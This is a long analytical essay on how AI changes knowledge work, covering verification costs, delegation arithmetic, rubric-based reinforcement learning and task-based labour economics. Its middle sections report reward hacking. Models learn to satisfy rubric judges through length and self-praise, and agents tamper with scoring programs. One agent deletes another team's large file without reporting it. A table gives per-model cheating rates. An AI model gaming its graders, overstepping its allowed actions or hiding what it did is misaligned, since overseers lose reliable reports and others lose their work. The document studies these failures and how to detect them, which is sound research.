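Both clients accept the same forecast, but the saver should buy and the couple should not. Buying is worthwhile when the probability of success is greater than L / (G + L), where G is the value of the gain and L is the size of the loss. That threshold is 62.5% for the saver and about 91% for the couple.

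Better forecasts can make judgement less important. If the forecast in the table rises to 95%, buying is worth +4.5 to the couple, and they should buy as well. With a perfect forecast the two clients would never disagree, because both want the shares if the deal succeeds and neither wants them if it fails. But better forecasts don't have this effect when people rank the outcomes themselves differently, like the colleagues who disagree about whether the research budget should earn returns this year or train junior staff. They would still disagree if they knew exactly what each budget would achieve.

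Agrawal and his co-authors add that judgement and prediction are complements, meaning that judgement becomes more valuable as prediction gets cheaper. Catalini and colleagues describe a recent version of this argument, in which a machine has to act on judgements somebody specified beforehand, while a person can adapt on the spot. The machine's resulting disadvantage is called the flexibility gap. If the couple's house purchase collapses in February, an agent working from January's numbers will keep them in cash needlessly. As the tools improve, flexible judgement becomes more valuable and full automation becomes less likely. According to Justified Posteriors' *avi goldfarb on prediction machines*, Goldfarb allows that deciding how much to prepare for "Black Swan" events, which are very rare and very damaging, may remain a role for human judgement. Past data are little help in predicting such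 events, so the decision depends mostly on how bad people think the outcome would be.

The flexibility gap is an assumption, though, and it now looks less secure. An agent that can read the couple's messages, or ask them, can update their numbers as fast as a human adviser could. The couple's remaining job would be to say what they want.

### Checking as work

In *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, a November 2026 lecture at Emory University, the economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) split knowledge work into production, verification and judgement. Production is about whether we can make the thing at all, verification whether it is correct, and judgement whether it is what we wanted. AI has sharply reduced the work needed to produce code, data analysis and proofs. The analyst can now have ten memos in a morning, but she still has to find out which contain mistakes and whether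 any answers her manager's question.

Verifying results takes longer than it sounds. According to Stanford advice on using AI, a careful researcher examines the data, questions the assumptions, looks for missing values and reruns the analysis, because code that runs without errors can still give a wrong answer. In *AI-integrated research; a novel tradeoff and partial solution*, Fletcher writes that he and his colleagues can now find out with little effort which of their ideas are likely to work. But they have far more promising projects than they have time to finish, partly because of the checking. They always had to review the work of co-authors and assistants, but AI makes new types of errors in unexpected places. Ryan Briggs, in *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research*, predicts that deciding which results to believe, and getting people to pay attention to them, will become the bottlenecks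 in social science.

Catalini and colleagues give the cost of human checking a formula:

c_H(i) = w × t_fb(i) / S

Here t_fb is the feedback latency, S is the checker's stock of experience and w is her wage. An experienced checker can sense how a long process will turn out without waiting for it, so she works faster, but her wage is higher. If a senior partner has twice the experience of a junior colleague and three times the wage, her check costs one and a half times as much. Latency raises the cost even when nobody is working, because in the model whoever approves the work is responsible until the outcome is known. The formula is a rough measure that fits venture capital well but a wedding poem poorly, and it misses work that can be judged soon, but only by reading 300 pages.

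The more important claim is that a manager who can tell whether one agent's work is good can't do the same for a hundred agents working at once. If she knows good work only when she sees it, she also can't write her standard into a contract or a set of instructions. So the three economists conclude that verification, more than judgement, will be the lasting limit on what AI can usefully do.

A firm could use another AI to check the first. In their model, this becomes almost free as computing gets cheaper, and it works well as long as the two systems make different mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its jobs wrong. If a checker misses one in ten of those errors, for reasons unrelated to the agent's weaknesses, 1% of all jobs get through with a mistake. If the checker was trained on the same data and misses eight in ten, for the same reasons the agent made them, 8% get through. The checker's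 reports look equally reassuring in both cases. But people can measure this overlap and reduce it, for instance by using checkers with different training, so it is not obviously a permanent barrier to automated checking.

### When delegation pays

Whether a person should hand a task to a machine comes down to a simple comparison. Delegation pays when

AI cost + checking cost + (chance of failure × cost of redoing the work) < cost of a person doing it

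Suppose a task would take a person 10 hours. An AI needs the equivalent of 0.1 hours and succeeds 60% of the time. When it fails, the person does the task by hand.

| Case | AI time | Checking | Expected redoing | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% success, 2-hour check | 0.1 | 2 | 4 | 6.1 |
| 60% success, 7-hour check | 0.1 | 7 | 4 | 11.1 |
| 95% success, 7-hour check | 0.1 | 7 | 0.5 | 7.6 |

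Delegation saves almost four hours when the check takes two hours. If the check takes seven, the person would be better off doing the work herself, even though the same AI is right just as often. At a 60% success rate, delegation saves time only if the check takes less than 5.9 hours.

The quick check also saves time when the person asks for another attempt instead of redoing a failed job by hand. If each attempt has an independent 60% chance of success, she needs 1.67 attempts on average, and the total falls to about 3.5 hours. With the seven-hour check, repeated attempts take nearly 12 hours. A model that fails a task once will often fail it again, so the real saving is likely to be smaller.

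With a better AI that succeeds 95% of the time (the bottom row of the table), delegating saves time even with the slow check. The person spends 7 hours checking and an average of half an hour redoing failed work, so checking makes up about 93% of the human work on the task. Even a perfect AI would only reduce the total to 7.1 hours as long as somebody insists on the check. This is the best argument that checking will remain human work, and it doesn't depend on AI being bad at anything.

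It also shows a weakness in the argument, because she could skip the check. At 95% success, delegating without checking takes 0.1 hours plus 5% of the damage an undetected mistake would do. That total is less than 7.6 hours unless the damage exceeds 150 hours of work, and a mistake in most memos would do less damage than that. If the firm bears only a third of the damage and its customers bear the rest, it will skip the check until the total reaches 450 hours. Catalini and colleagues call the part that falls on other people a "Trojan Horse" externality, and they think competition will push firms towards it. So the need for checking doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay people to check.

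### Answering for the result

Jane Wu, who co-authored this theory, presented it at a California state senator's town hall in July (*Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, 2026). One of her remedies is to put a price on the risk by making firms liable for output they didn't check, so that safe work becomes a competitive advantage. She pictures the firm of the future as a sandwich, with directors on top who set goals, AI agents in the middle, and people at the bottom who verify the work, certify it and carry the liability.

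Osmani treats answering for work as a matter of professional conduct. An engineer who puts her name to a change can't excuse broken code by saying "the AI did it", even if an agent wrote it. She should understand what she released and know how to repair it.

In principle a machine could check work as well as a person, but it can't be accountable in the same way, because it can't lose a licence or its savings, or go to prison. Part of what a client buys from an auditor or a surgeon is the knowledge that somebody has something to lose. Accountability therefore gives people a role even where the machine makes better decisions than they do, a role that can't be justified by their skill.

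Answering for work may not take much labor, however. An insurer answers for thousands of houses it has never visited. A fund could have one partner sign for the output of 200 agents, and if insuring against errors costs less than her time, she needn't read much of it. A company with hardly any employees can also bear liability. Law and custom could require a named person to have read the work, as they do in some professions, but that requirement would come from legislators and clients, not from the technology.

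Some decisions also raise the question of who *ought* to make them, regardless of who would make them best. People may want a say in how their town is run even if a machine would run it better, so this reason for human control would hold even if Chen were wrong that people are better at choosing. It seems strong for governing a society and weak for driving a car, and most office decisions fall somewhere in between. For example, if a bank lets an AI approve loans 10,000 times a month, over a year those decisions determine who in the town can buy a house.

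### "Ungraded now" does not mean "ungradable"

An obvious objection is that the list of things machines can't learn has been wrong before. In 2003 it included driving in city traffic and reading handwriting. Chen and Osmani describe which work lacks an answer key in 2026, but someone may write one later.

The position is easier to challenge on this point than its supporters tend to admit. Chen's company rates candidates on how well they choose problems, so his interviewers evidently believe they can recognise good choosing within a few hours. If they can, a developer could collect several thousand rated sessions and train a model on the ratings. If the interviewers are wrong, Chen has less reason to think he has identified the skill that matters. In *Career in the age of AI agents*, Maciej Michalewski, who runs a recruitment-software company, agrees with most of the essay but says finding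 the right problem is harder to measure than solving a given one.

Chen can reply that a test good enough to choose between people may still be useless for training a model. A candidate takes the interview once and has little chance to learn what pleases the interviewers. A model that practised on their ratings a million times would learn that, whether or not its choices were any good. This is reward hacking again, and it is a serious obstacle, but developers work on it every day and better tests would reduce it.

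Osmani's *Earning taste and judgment* has a similar difficulty. It treats taste as compressed experience, a kind of pattern-matching that people have to earn, and cites the programmer Kent Beck's view that AI agents are unlikely ever to have it. But machine learning also picks up patterns from a great deal of experience. If taste is pattern-matching, people's advantage depends on a shortage of suitable examples, which could end.

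Catalini and colleagues accept the objection almost completely. In their model, people keep only the tasks that nobody has yet managed to measure. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a programmer turns it into an automatic test, it counts as ordinary execution. Unmeasured checking therefore stays with people by definition, and the question is how fast the unmeasured part shrinks. Catalini and colleagues expect it to shrink quickly, partly because of the experts' own work. Each time a lawyer corrects an AI's draft contract, the software can record the correction as training data. They write the growth of knowledge as ordinary research plus a term β × T_nm, where T_nm is the time experts spend on unmeasured work and β is the share of it that digital systems manage to capture. The more the experts check, the sooner they can be replaced, which the paper calls the "Codifier's Curse". Lawyers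 as a group might do better to keep their reasoning to themselves, but if one lawyer refuses to sell it, another will.

They also disagree with Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb about judgement, arguing that agents can already look for opportunities by trying combinations of known ideas. They expect that agents able to simulate the results of their actions will soon work out for themselves what to do in new situations. On that view, the flexibility gap narrows each time somebody finds a way to measure what an expert was responding to. Their evidence for the timing is weak, since most of this is a theoretical model and a forecast, but the direction they predict matches what happened to handwriting.

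Some obstacles to scoring a choice are easier to remove than others. Better records and simulations can shorten the wait for results, and people can write down the context. Large numbers of choices reduce the effect of luck, and a company with a million users sees more choices in a week than an analyst makes in her life. Disagreement about goals is harder to remove. Catalini and colleagues call settling such conflicts "intent arbitration" and list it among the roles that people will keep, alongside verifying work and acting without precedent. Whether people choose better than machines is a separate question that only direct comparisons can settle, and the hopeful account relies too heavily on the assumption that they do.

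Suppose a model could predict with 95% accuracy how each of the fund's partners would vote on the research budget. It could propose the split most likely to pass and save them a long meeting. But there is no fact about which split is right for the model to learn, and the partners would still be entitled to change their minds. This is a solid reason to think the decision will stay with them, but a much weaker reason to expect it to take up much of anyone's time. They might spend an afternoon a year on it, or read the model's proposal, find it reasonable, and sign.

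## The case that almost any task can be given a grade

Osmani's career advice assumes that some work has an answer key and some doesn't. In *Answer Keys Are Authored, Not Found*, James Phoenix (2026) replied in July that whether work has an answer key depends on the tools people have built. Teachers write the answers that schools mark against, and programmers write the tests that check whether code works. Each new test an engineer writes makes it possible to grade another task that used to need somebody's judgement.

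Phoenix accepts most of what Osmani says about the present, but he objects to the idea that engineers can stay safe by moving to work machines can't grade yet, because there is less and less of it. He would rather they wrote automated checks. Suppose an engineer notices that an agent's code hides errors it ought to report. If she only repairs the code, she will have to catch the same fault again, but a rule that rejects such code will run on every later change. Phoenix suggests that engineers log every objection they make to an agent's work for a week and count how many they could have written as checks. He expects most would qualify. He gives no results from anyone who has tried this, though, and checks are unusually easy to write in programming.

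He thinks checks cannot cover three parts of the job. Someone must choose the problem, a task he thinks has no scoring function. Someone must audit the checks, because each one only approximates what people want, and an agent will keep satisfying a bad one indefinitely. And someone must be accountable for the result, as Osmani also argues.

His argument that choosing problems will stay with people is weak. If a missing answer key usually means that nobody has built one yet, he needs to explain why choosing problems is an exception, and he doesn't. The argument for auditing is stronger. A firm can write checks that test its other checks, but somebody still has to decide whether the final check matches what the firm wants.

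### Rebuilding jobs as training environments

Some people want to do for whole jobs what Phoenix does for pieces of code. *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) announces a start-up that will build simulated workplaces covering "the full scope of what people do at their jobs", including long tasks with no clear criteria for success, coordinating with other people, and changing priorities when something goes wrong. The founders believe they can eventually automate most white-collar jobs, according to The Star's *This AI company wants to take your job* (2025).

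Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink describe such a workplace as a virtual machine with an email inbox, a Slack account, a web browser and some coding tools. Mechanize compares each task inside it to a take-home test for job applicants. Each task consists of a prompt, enough time and space to do the work, and a grader or rubric for scoring the result numerically. AI companies buy the tasks and use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

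The fund analyst's job shows why this might work. A developer could invent a fund, 50 companies and ten years of accounts, and hide a failing subsidiary in one of the companies. An agent could then spend a simulated quarter deciding which companies to study, and the developer could restart the quarter as often as she liked. Unlike anyone in the real market, she would know what the agent had missed at the companies it skipped, because she put it there. The weakness is that the agent learns to find the kinds of trouble that developers think of hiding.

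In *How to fully automate software engineering*, published in May 2025, the founders wrote that AI already beat most human engineers on narrow coding tasks, but acknowledged that it could still only assist them in their jobs (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025).

### Learning from what happens

Mechanize's engineers decide what counts as good work. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the well-known reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) see that as a limit. They call it "human prejudgement" when an expert rates an agent's advice before anyone has followed it. An agent trained on such ratings can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton would use "grounded" rewards, which measure the consequences of the agent's actions. A person who has eaten a cake and says it was tasty provides a grounded reward, while an expert who reads the recipe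 and predicts that it will be tasty does not.

They argue that such signals are everywhere, including profit, exam results, energy use and error rates. A health assistant could learn from its user's sleep, heart rate and activity over many months. To keep the agent working towards what its user wants, they suggest a second neural network that decides which signals to count. If the user asks to get fitter, this network would combine steps, sleep and heart rate, and change the mixture if she later says she is unhappy with the results. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning.

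Silver and Sutton's main recent example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by practising against a proof checker. But a proof checker is about the best grader anyone has. They describe the health assistant as a possibility and report no experiment with one, so their evidence comes from tasks that are easy to grade.

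### Four ways to make a grade

A developer who wants to score an ungraded task can train a model on human preferences, write a rubric, build a simulated workplace, or wait for the real outcome.

To make a preference model, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one in each. A model then learns to give each answer a score r such that the chance of a person preferring A to B is 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). If A scores one point more than B, about 73% of people should prefer it. The method needs no theory of what makes an answer good, but it takes a great many comparisons. Such models also tend to reward superficial features such as length and formatting. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Leo Gao and colleagues that training against a preference model improves answers up to a point, after which a more trustworthy score begins to fall.

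A rubric breaks quality into criteria that an AI judge can check separately. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had an AI model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. Each criterion had a weight, and a judge model decided whether an answer met it. The reward was

r = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

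In the version that scored best, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave a single rating out of ten. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small open model this way, using the same GRPO algorithm as DeepSeek. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. It scored up to 31% higher than a model trained on a judge's overall impression. They also ran a smaller comparison, training on about 3,500 of the conversations and testing on 1,000 others:

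| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The AI-written rubrics did as well as the human ones, but only when the model writing them was given a good answer. The method therefore still needed expert knowledge, though writing one answer per question takes much less work than rating every attempt. Training the model to imitate examples gave the worst results, so in this test the model learned more from rubric-based grades than from examples.

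Later work has extended the method. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which combining rubric scores with exact scores worked better than using either alone. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) apply rubrics to agents, with guidance from subject experts.

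Simulated workplaces cost much more to set up. Mechanize's *Senior Software Engineer* job listing offered $500,000 a year to people who build them. If an engineer finished one good task a week, each would cost about $10,000 in salary alone. That is a trivial amount for work that millions of people do, but far too much for the fund's annual budget meeting. Companies can save on design by recording real work, and Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink note that Meta has begun capturing its employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and screenshots. But a recording of the budget meeting doesn't include a score, so the developer still has to write a rubric for it.

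People also disagree about how much good training environments will achieve. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, a forum post from September 2025, mocks the hope that better environments are all AI companies need for progress to jump. Even without a jump, companies could keep finding valuable skills that their models lack and building environments to teach them, as long as each environment pays for itself. Mercor (2025), a firm that supplies experts to AI developers, argues that people will have work building these environments as long as they can do tasks that agents can't. Mercor profits if that is true, but the claim is plausible. If so, the work would shift to new tasks whenever the models caught up.

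Grading work by its real outcomes doesn't require anyone to design a test, but it takes time. Developers can shorten the wait by using early signals, such as whether the analyst's forecast of next quarter's revenue was right, or by training a model to predict the slow result, as researchers have done for the impact of scientific papers. But an early signal may have little to do with the final result, and an agent that learns by trial and error with clients' money loses some of it when it makes mistakes.

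### Ten criteria for an investment memo

Suppose the fund wants to train a model to write good investment memos. The manager writes ten criteria and gives them the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used: 1.0 for essential points, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

Two memos assess the company from the earlier valuation example, which has a market value of $1.9 billion. Memo A is two pages long and advises against buying. It points out that the company is worth $2 billion if it grows at 4% a year but only $1.67 billion at 3%, and that the higher figure depends on one contract that ends next year. Memo B is 15 pages long, expects 4% growth and advises buying. Its "Key assumptions" section lists five assumptions but doesn't test any of them.

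| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a clear recommendation | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Names the assumption that matters most and tests it | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Figures match the published accounts | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Doesn't present forecasts as facts | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how the company makes money | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Compares the price with three competitors | 0.7 | No | Yes |
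| Lists at least three risks | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Reviews the managers' record | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Opens with a one-page summary | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Shows ten years of share prices | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Total | 6.9 | 4.6 (67%) | 5.9 (86%) |

Memo B wins easily. If the contract lapses and growth falls to 3%, a fund that followed the memo's advice will have paid 14% more than the shares are worth. Every criterion is sensible and the judge applied them all correctly, but B made up for missing the one point that mattered by collecting five easy ones.

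The manager could give more weight to testing the main assumption, but A would win only if that weight exceeded 2.3, more than twice the weight of any other essential point. She would also have to know in advance which criterion would be decisive. For another company, it might be the managers' record, because the chief executive has bankrupted two firms.

Alternatively, she could group the criteria and give credit for a group only when a memo meets every criterion in it. The first four rows could form one group worth 3.9; the business model, competitors and managers another worth 1.7; and the remaining three a third worth 1.3. Memo A would then get 57% and memo B 43%. But if a careless judge ticks the second criterion for memo B because it has the heading "Key assumptions", B scores 100% under either system.

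### Goodhart's law

The memo is an example of Goodhart's law, which is often stated as "a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target." Before anyone trained on the manager's rubric, memos that met more of its criteria were probably better on average, because analysts who compare competitors also tend to be careful about assumptions. But training on the rubric rewards the comparison whether or not it was done carefully.

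*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts this into a formula. Its model of an AI judge's score is

score = true quality + bias + noise

where the bias includes a taste for long answers, for flattery and for answers that vouch for themselves. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the score through the bias while true quality stays flat or falls. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a case of self-praise, in which judges gave high marks to answers that merely claimed to be correct. In one training run, the judge eventually gave full marks to all eight attempts on 41% of the questions. As in the arithmetic example, a group of equal scores teaches the model nothing more about quality.

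*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the memo's problem in medical advice. Its researchers, some of them at ByteDance, trained a small model on a weighted sum of criteria, and the model's coverage of the rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria, written by physicians and kept out of training, that measured whether the answer got the main decision right for that patient. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case.

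They could see the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a specific medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as rewording an answer changed it.

Agents that carry out tasks can cheat more directly, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often this happens on ordinary tasks, using 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it.

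| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

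The estimates are rough, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers. The rates also depend heavily on the test. In July, Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that every model the UK's AI Security Institute had tried on its cybersecurity tests attempted to cheat at least sometimes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs.

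### Do better graders solve the problem?

People who think almost any task can be graded can reasonably reply that graders improve too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of that reply. They trained copies of a small model on medical and science rubrics, some with a weak judge and some with a strong one. The weak judge, GPT-4o mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 76% to 82% of criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92%. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the model had just begun to satisfy and counted how many the whole panel rejected.

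| Training judge | Wrong credits, medicine | Wrong credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

So a better judge helped a lot. With the weak one, most of what the model learned late in training was how to fool it. This casts some doubt on the 31% gain that Gunjal and colleagues reported, because GPT-4o mini was their judge in both training and evaluation. Their method also raised scores by up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test, where a lenient judge could not have inflated the scores.

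Mahmoud and colleagues then asked whether the answers had improved. For the medical model trained with the strong judge, judges using the rubric preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions. When the same kind of judges compared the answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded answers for including something, and hardly any penalised errors or wordiness. Listing every way an answer can go wrong is much harder than listing what a good one should include.

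A stronger judge can't fix that, but a better rubric might. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* kept its criteria but grouped them, much as the manager did with her memo, and added a clause to each group that cancelled the group's credit if the answer had a serious fault, such as delaying urgent care. Coverage rose further, to 35.0, and the score on the physicians' criteria recovered from 26.0 to 36.8. That is still well below the untrained model's 54.1, although the untrained model scored that high partly by giving cautious answers that left out most of what the rubrics asked for. *RubricArmor* instead fixes defects in the rubric before training, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of the criteria at each step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice.

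The damage also varies by subject. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two AI judges compared answers without a rubric. Both almost always preferred the trained model's creative and practical writing. In science, one preferred the trained model nearly every time and the other preferred the untrained model about 90% of the time. The manufactured grade seems to have worked for writing, at least by the standards of AI judges, but a developer wouldn't know which judge to believe about science.

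Direct cheating looks easier to reduce. Anthropic's rate in the Gray Swan test fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, and detection is improving. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known shortcuts into computer tasks so that a program can reliably tell when an agent takes one. But catching a cheat doesn't always stop it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments on about 20,000 agents that could see one another's work, in which 34% of the agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the same cheat. An agent can also write memo B without touching the scoring program or breaking any rule.

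In each of the rubric studies, the researchers found the problem by comparing the training score with a standard they trusted more, such as physicians' criteria or a panel of stronger models. Phoenix thinks this auditing will stay with people, but AI can do much of it where a better standard exists, as it did for Mahmoud and colleagues. Nobody at the fund has such a standard for the research budget, so if a model learned to produce budgets that scored well but served the fund badly, the partners might not find out for years.

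## The case that the mix of tasks in a job matters more than grading

Suppose a developer builds a good grader for investment memos, and an AI learns to write them as well as a fund's analyst does. The analyst might lose her job, or she might keep it and earn more. Many economists think the outcome depends less on what the AI has learned than on which other tasks her job contains, how closely the tasks fit together, and whether clients want more of what the job produces.

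In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the hopeful prediction that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. Joshua Gans answers in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that lawyers in that position might have less legal work, so firms would need fewer of them. He asks which conditions lead to each result.

### How tasks move to machines

Most economists start from the task-based model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo did much to develop. It treats production as a list of tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do. A firm gives a task to the machine when

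machine cost per hour / units the machine completes per hour < wage / units a person completes per hour

If the analyst costs $60 an hour and reconciles two accounts in that time, each account costs $30. If an agent uses $12 of computing an hour and reconciles six accounts, each costs $2, so the task goes to the agent. Grading matters here because practice raises the number of usable units a machine completes. But the rule also depends on prices, and it doesn't determine what happens to the analyst.

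Acemoglu and Restrepo add, in Gans's account, that automation displaces people from some tasks but also makes products cheaper, which can increase demand for them. Innovation also creates new tasks that people do better than machines. In a hypothetical economy with an output of 100, where buyers spread their spending evenly over 100 tasks and people do 80 of them, people earn 80. If machines took over 20 of those tasks and nothing else changed, people would earn 60. If cheaper production also raised output by 10%, they would earn 66. If people then took up ten new tasks as well, they would do 70 of 110 tasks and earn 70. Output would have to rise by about 26%, instead of 10%, for them to earn 80 again.

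New tasks help workers only if people can do them more cheaply than machines. History is encouraging. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson report that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940. But engineers had to design older machines for each task, so new tasks went to people by default. A system that learns from examples might pick up a new task before many people have trained for it.

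### Whether buyers want more

When a machine does part of a job, each unit of the product needs less labour. Whether the firm keeps its staff depends on how many more units it can sell. Economists measure this by the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose a firm sells company valuations, wages make up 80% of its costs, and AI halves the labour in each valuation. Ignoring the price of the AI, the cost of a valuation falls to 60% of its old level, and competition lowers the price by the same proportion. If e is the price elasticity of demand, sales become 0.6^(−e) times their old level, and employment becomes half that multiple of its own old level.

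| Elasticity of demand | Sales, compared with before | Employment, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 129% | 65% |
| 1 | 167% | 83% |
| 1.36 | 200% | 100% |
| 2 | 278% | 139% |

The same technology cuts a third of the jobs in the top row and adds more than a third in the bottom row. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas puts the line between losing and gaining jobs at a demand elasticity of 1. That is right if the price falls as fast as the labour needed per unit. In this example the price falls more slowly, because AI doesn't reduce the firm's rent or data bills, so the line is nearer 1.4.

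Elasticity, or how much demand changes with price, doesn't depend on whether a machine can grade the work. A company that needs one audit a year will still need only one if audits become cheap, while many people who never see a lawyer might pay $50 for a will. Employment can therefore grow in one job and shrink in another that is equally gradable. But nobody can observe how much of a service people would buy at a price that has never been offered.

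Strong demand also protects jobs less as AI takes over more of the work. If the labour in each valuation falls to 5% of its old level, the price falls only to 24% of its old level, because the other costs remain. The firm must then sell 20 times as many valuations to keep its staff, which requires a price elasticity of demand above 2.1. If AI does the whole valuation, higher demand creates no jobs producing valuations.

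### When one weak task spoils the rest

Automation can also change what the remaining tasks are worth. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model of work in which a single failure ruins everything, and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Output is the product of the quality of every task:

output = q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n

If a job has ten tasks, each done at quality 0.9, and output is the product of those qualities, output is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. Improving one task from 0.90 to 0.95 adds only 0.019, because mistakes in the other nine waste most of the improvement. If a machine raises those nine to 0.99, the same improvement in the tenth task adds 0.046, about 2.4 times as much (0.99^9 / 0.9^9), so the care a person takes with that task becomes more valuable. Autor applied this reasoning to automation in 2015, in a passage that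 the review *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker has only so many hours. When a machine takes over some of her tasks, she can spend longer on the others and do them better, which they call the "focus" mechanism. As Imas explains, each manual task in the model has a quality proportional to the time she gives it. If she had ten tasks and a machine takes k of them, output changes by a factor of

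(θ / q)^k × (10 / (10 − k))^(10 − k)

where θ is the machine's quality and q is the quality she managed before. With five tasks automated, she has twice as long for each of the other five. The machine could do its five only half as well as she did and the final output would be no worse. If it matched her old quality, output would rise 32-fold.

The 32-fold rise depends on the model's generous assumption that quality increases in proportion to the time spent on a task. Doubling the time spent on a memo rarely doubles its quality. With diminishing returns, focusing on fewer tasks still produces a gain, but a smaller one. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores, which add up the automatable tasks in a job, overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another in this way. They also find that firms may adopt several tools at once, because automating one task changes the return to automating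 the next.

A machine that can do the tenth task too limits what the firm should pay the worker. Suppose a perfect product sells for $1,000, machines do nine tasks at 0.99 quality each, and the worker, with all day to spend on the tenth, does it at 0.95 quality. The firm should pay her at most the revenue it would lose by using a machine instead, plus the cost of that machine.

| Machine's quality at the tenth task | Revenue the worker adds |
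|---|---|
| 0 (it can't do the task) | $868 |
| 0.5 | $411 |
| 0.8 | $137 |
| 0.9 | $46 |
| 0.95 | $0 |

When a worker does one of a job's ten tasks and machines do the rest, her value rises as machines improve at the other nine and falls as they improve at hers. Her pay can fall even before a machine matches her, because the firm could use one that is nearly as good. Gans acknowledges that wages become harder to predict once full automation is credible.

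Imas points out that firms also have more reason to automate the last task in a job than the first. Take a firm that pays 200 people $100,000 a year each to do a job with 20 tasks, where automating any one task costs $10 million. Automating the first task frees about 5% of their time, worth $1 million a year, so the investment takes ten years to pay back. Automating the last saves the whole payroll of $20 million a year, so it takes six months. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, than about management consultants, whose work combines seven or eight tasks.

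A reader commenting on the essay concluded that a consultant would become more and more valuable and then, suddenly, not valuable at all. If AI automates graded tasks first, a worker's value in the ungraded ones would rise and then drop. If the reader is right, a rising salary is poor evidence that a job is safe.

### Losing the expert part or the easy part

Who can do a job after automation also depends on which tasks the machine takes over. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two kinds of clerk whose work looked equally easy to computerise in 1980. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements. Inventory clerks checked stock against specifications, compiled inventories and worked out prices. Computers took over much of this routine work in both occupations, but the results were opposite.

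| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

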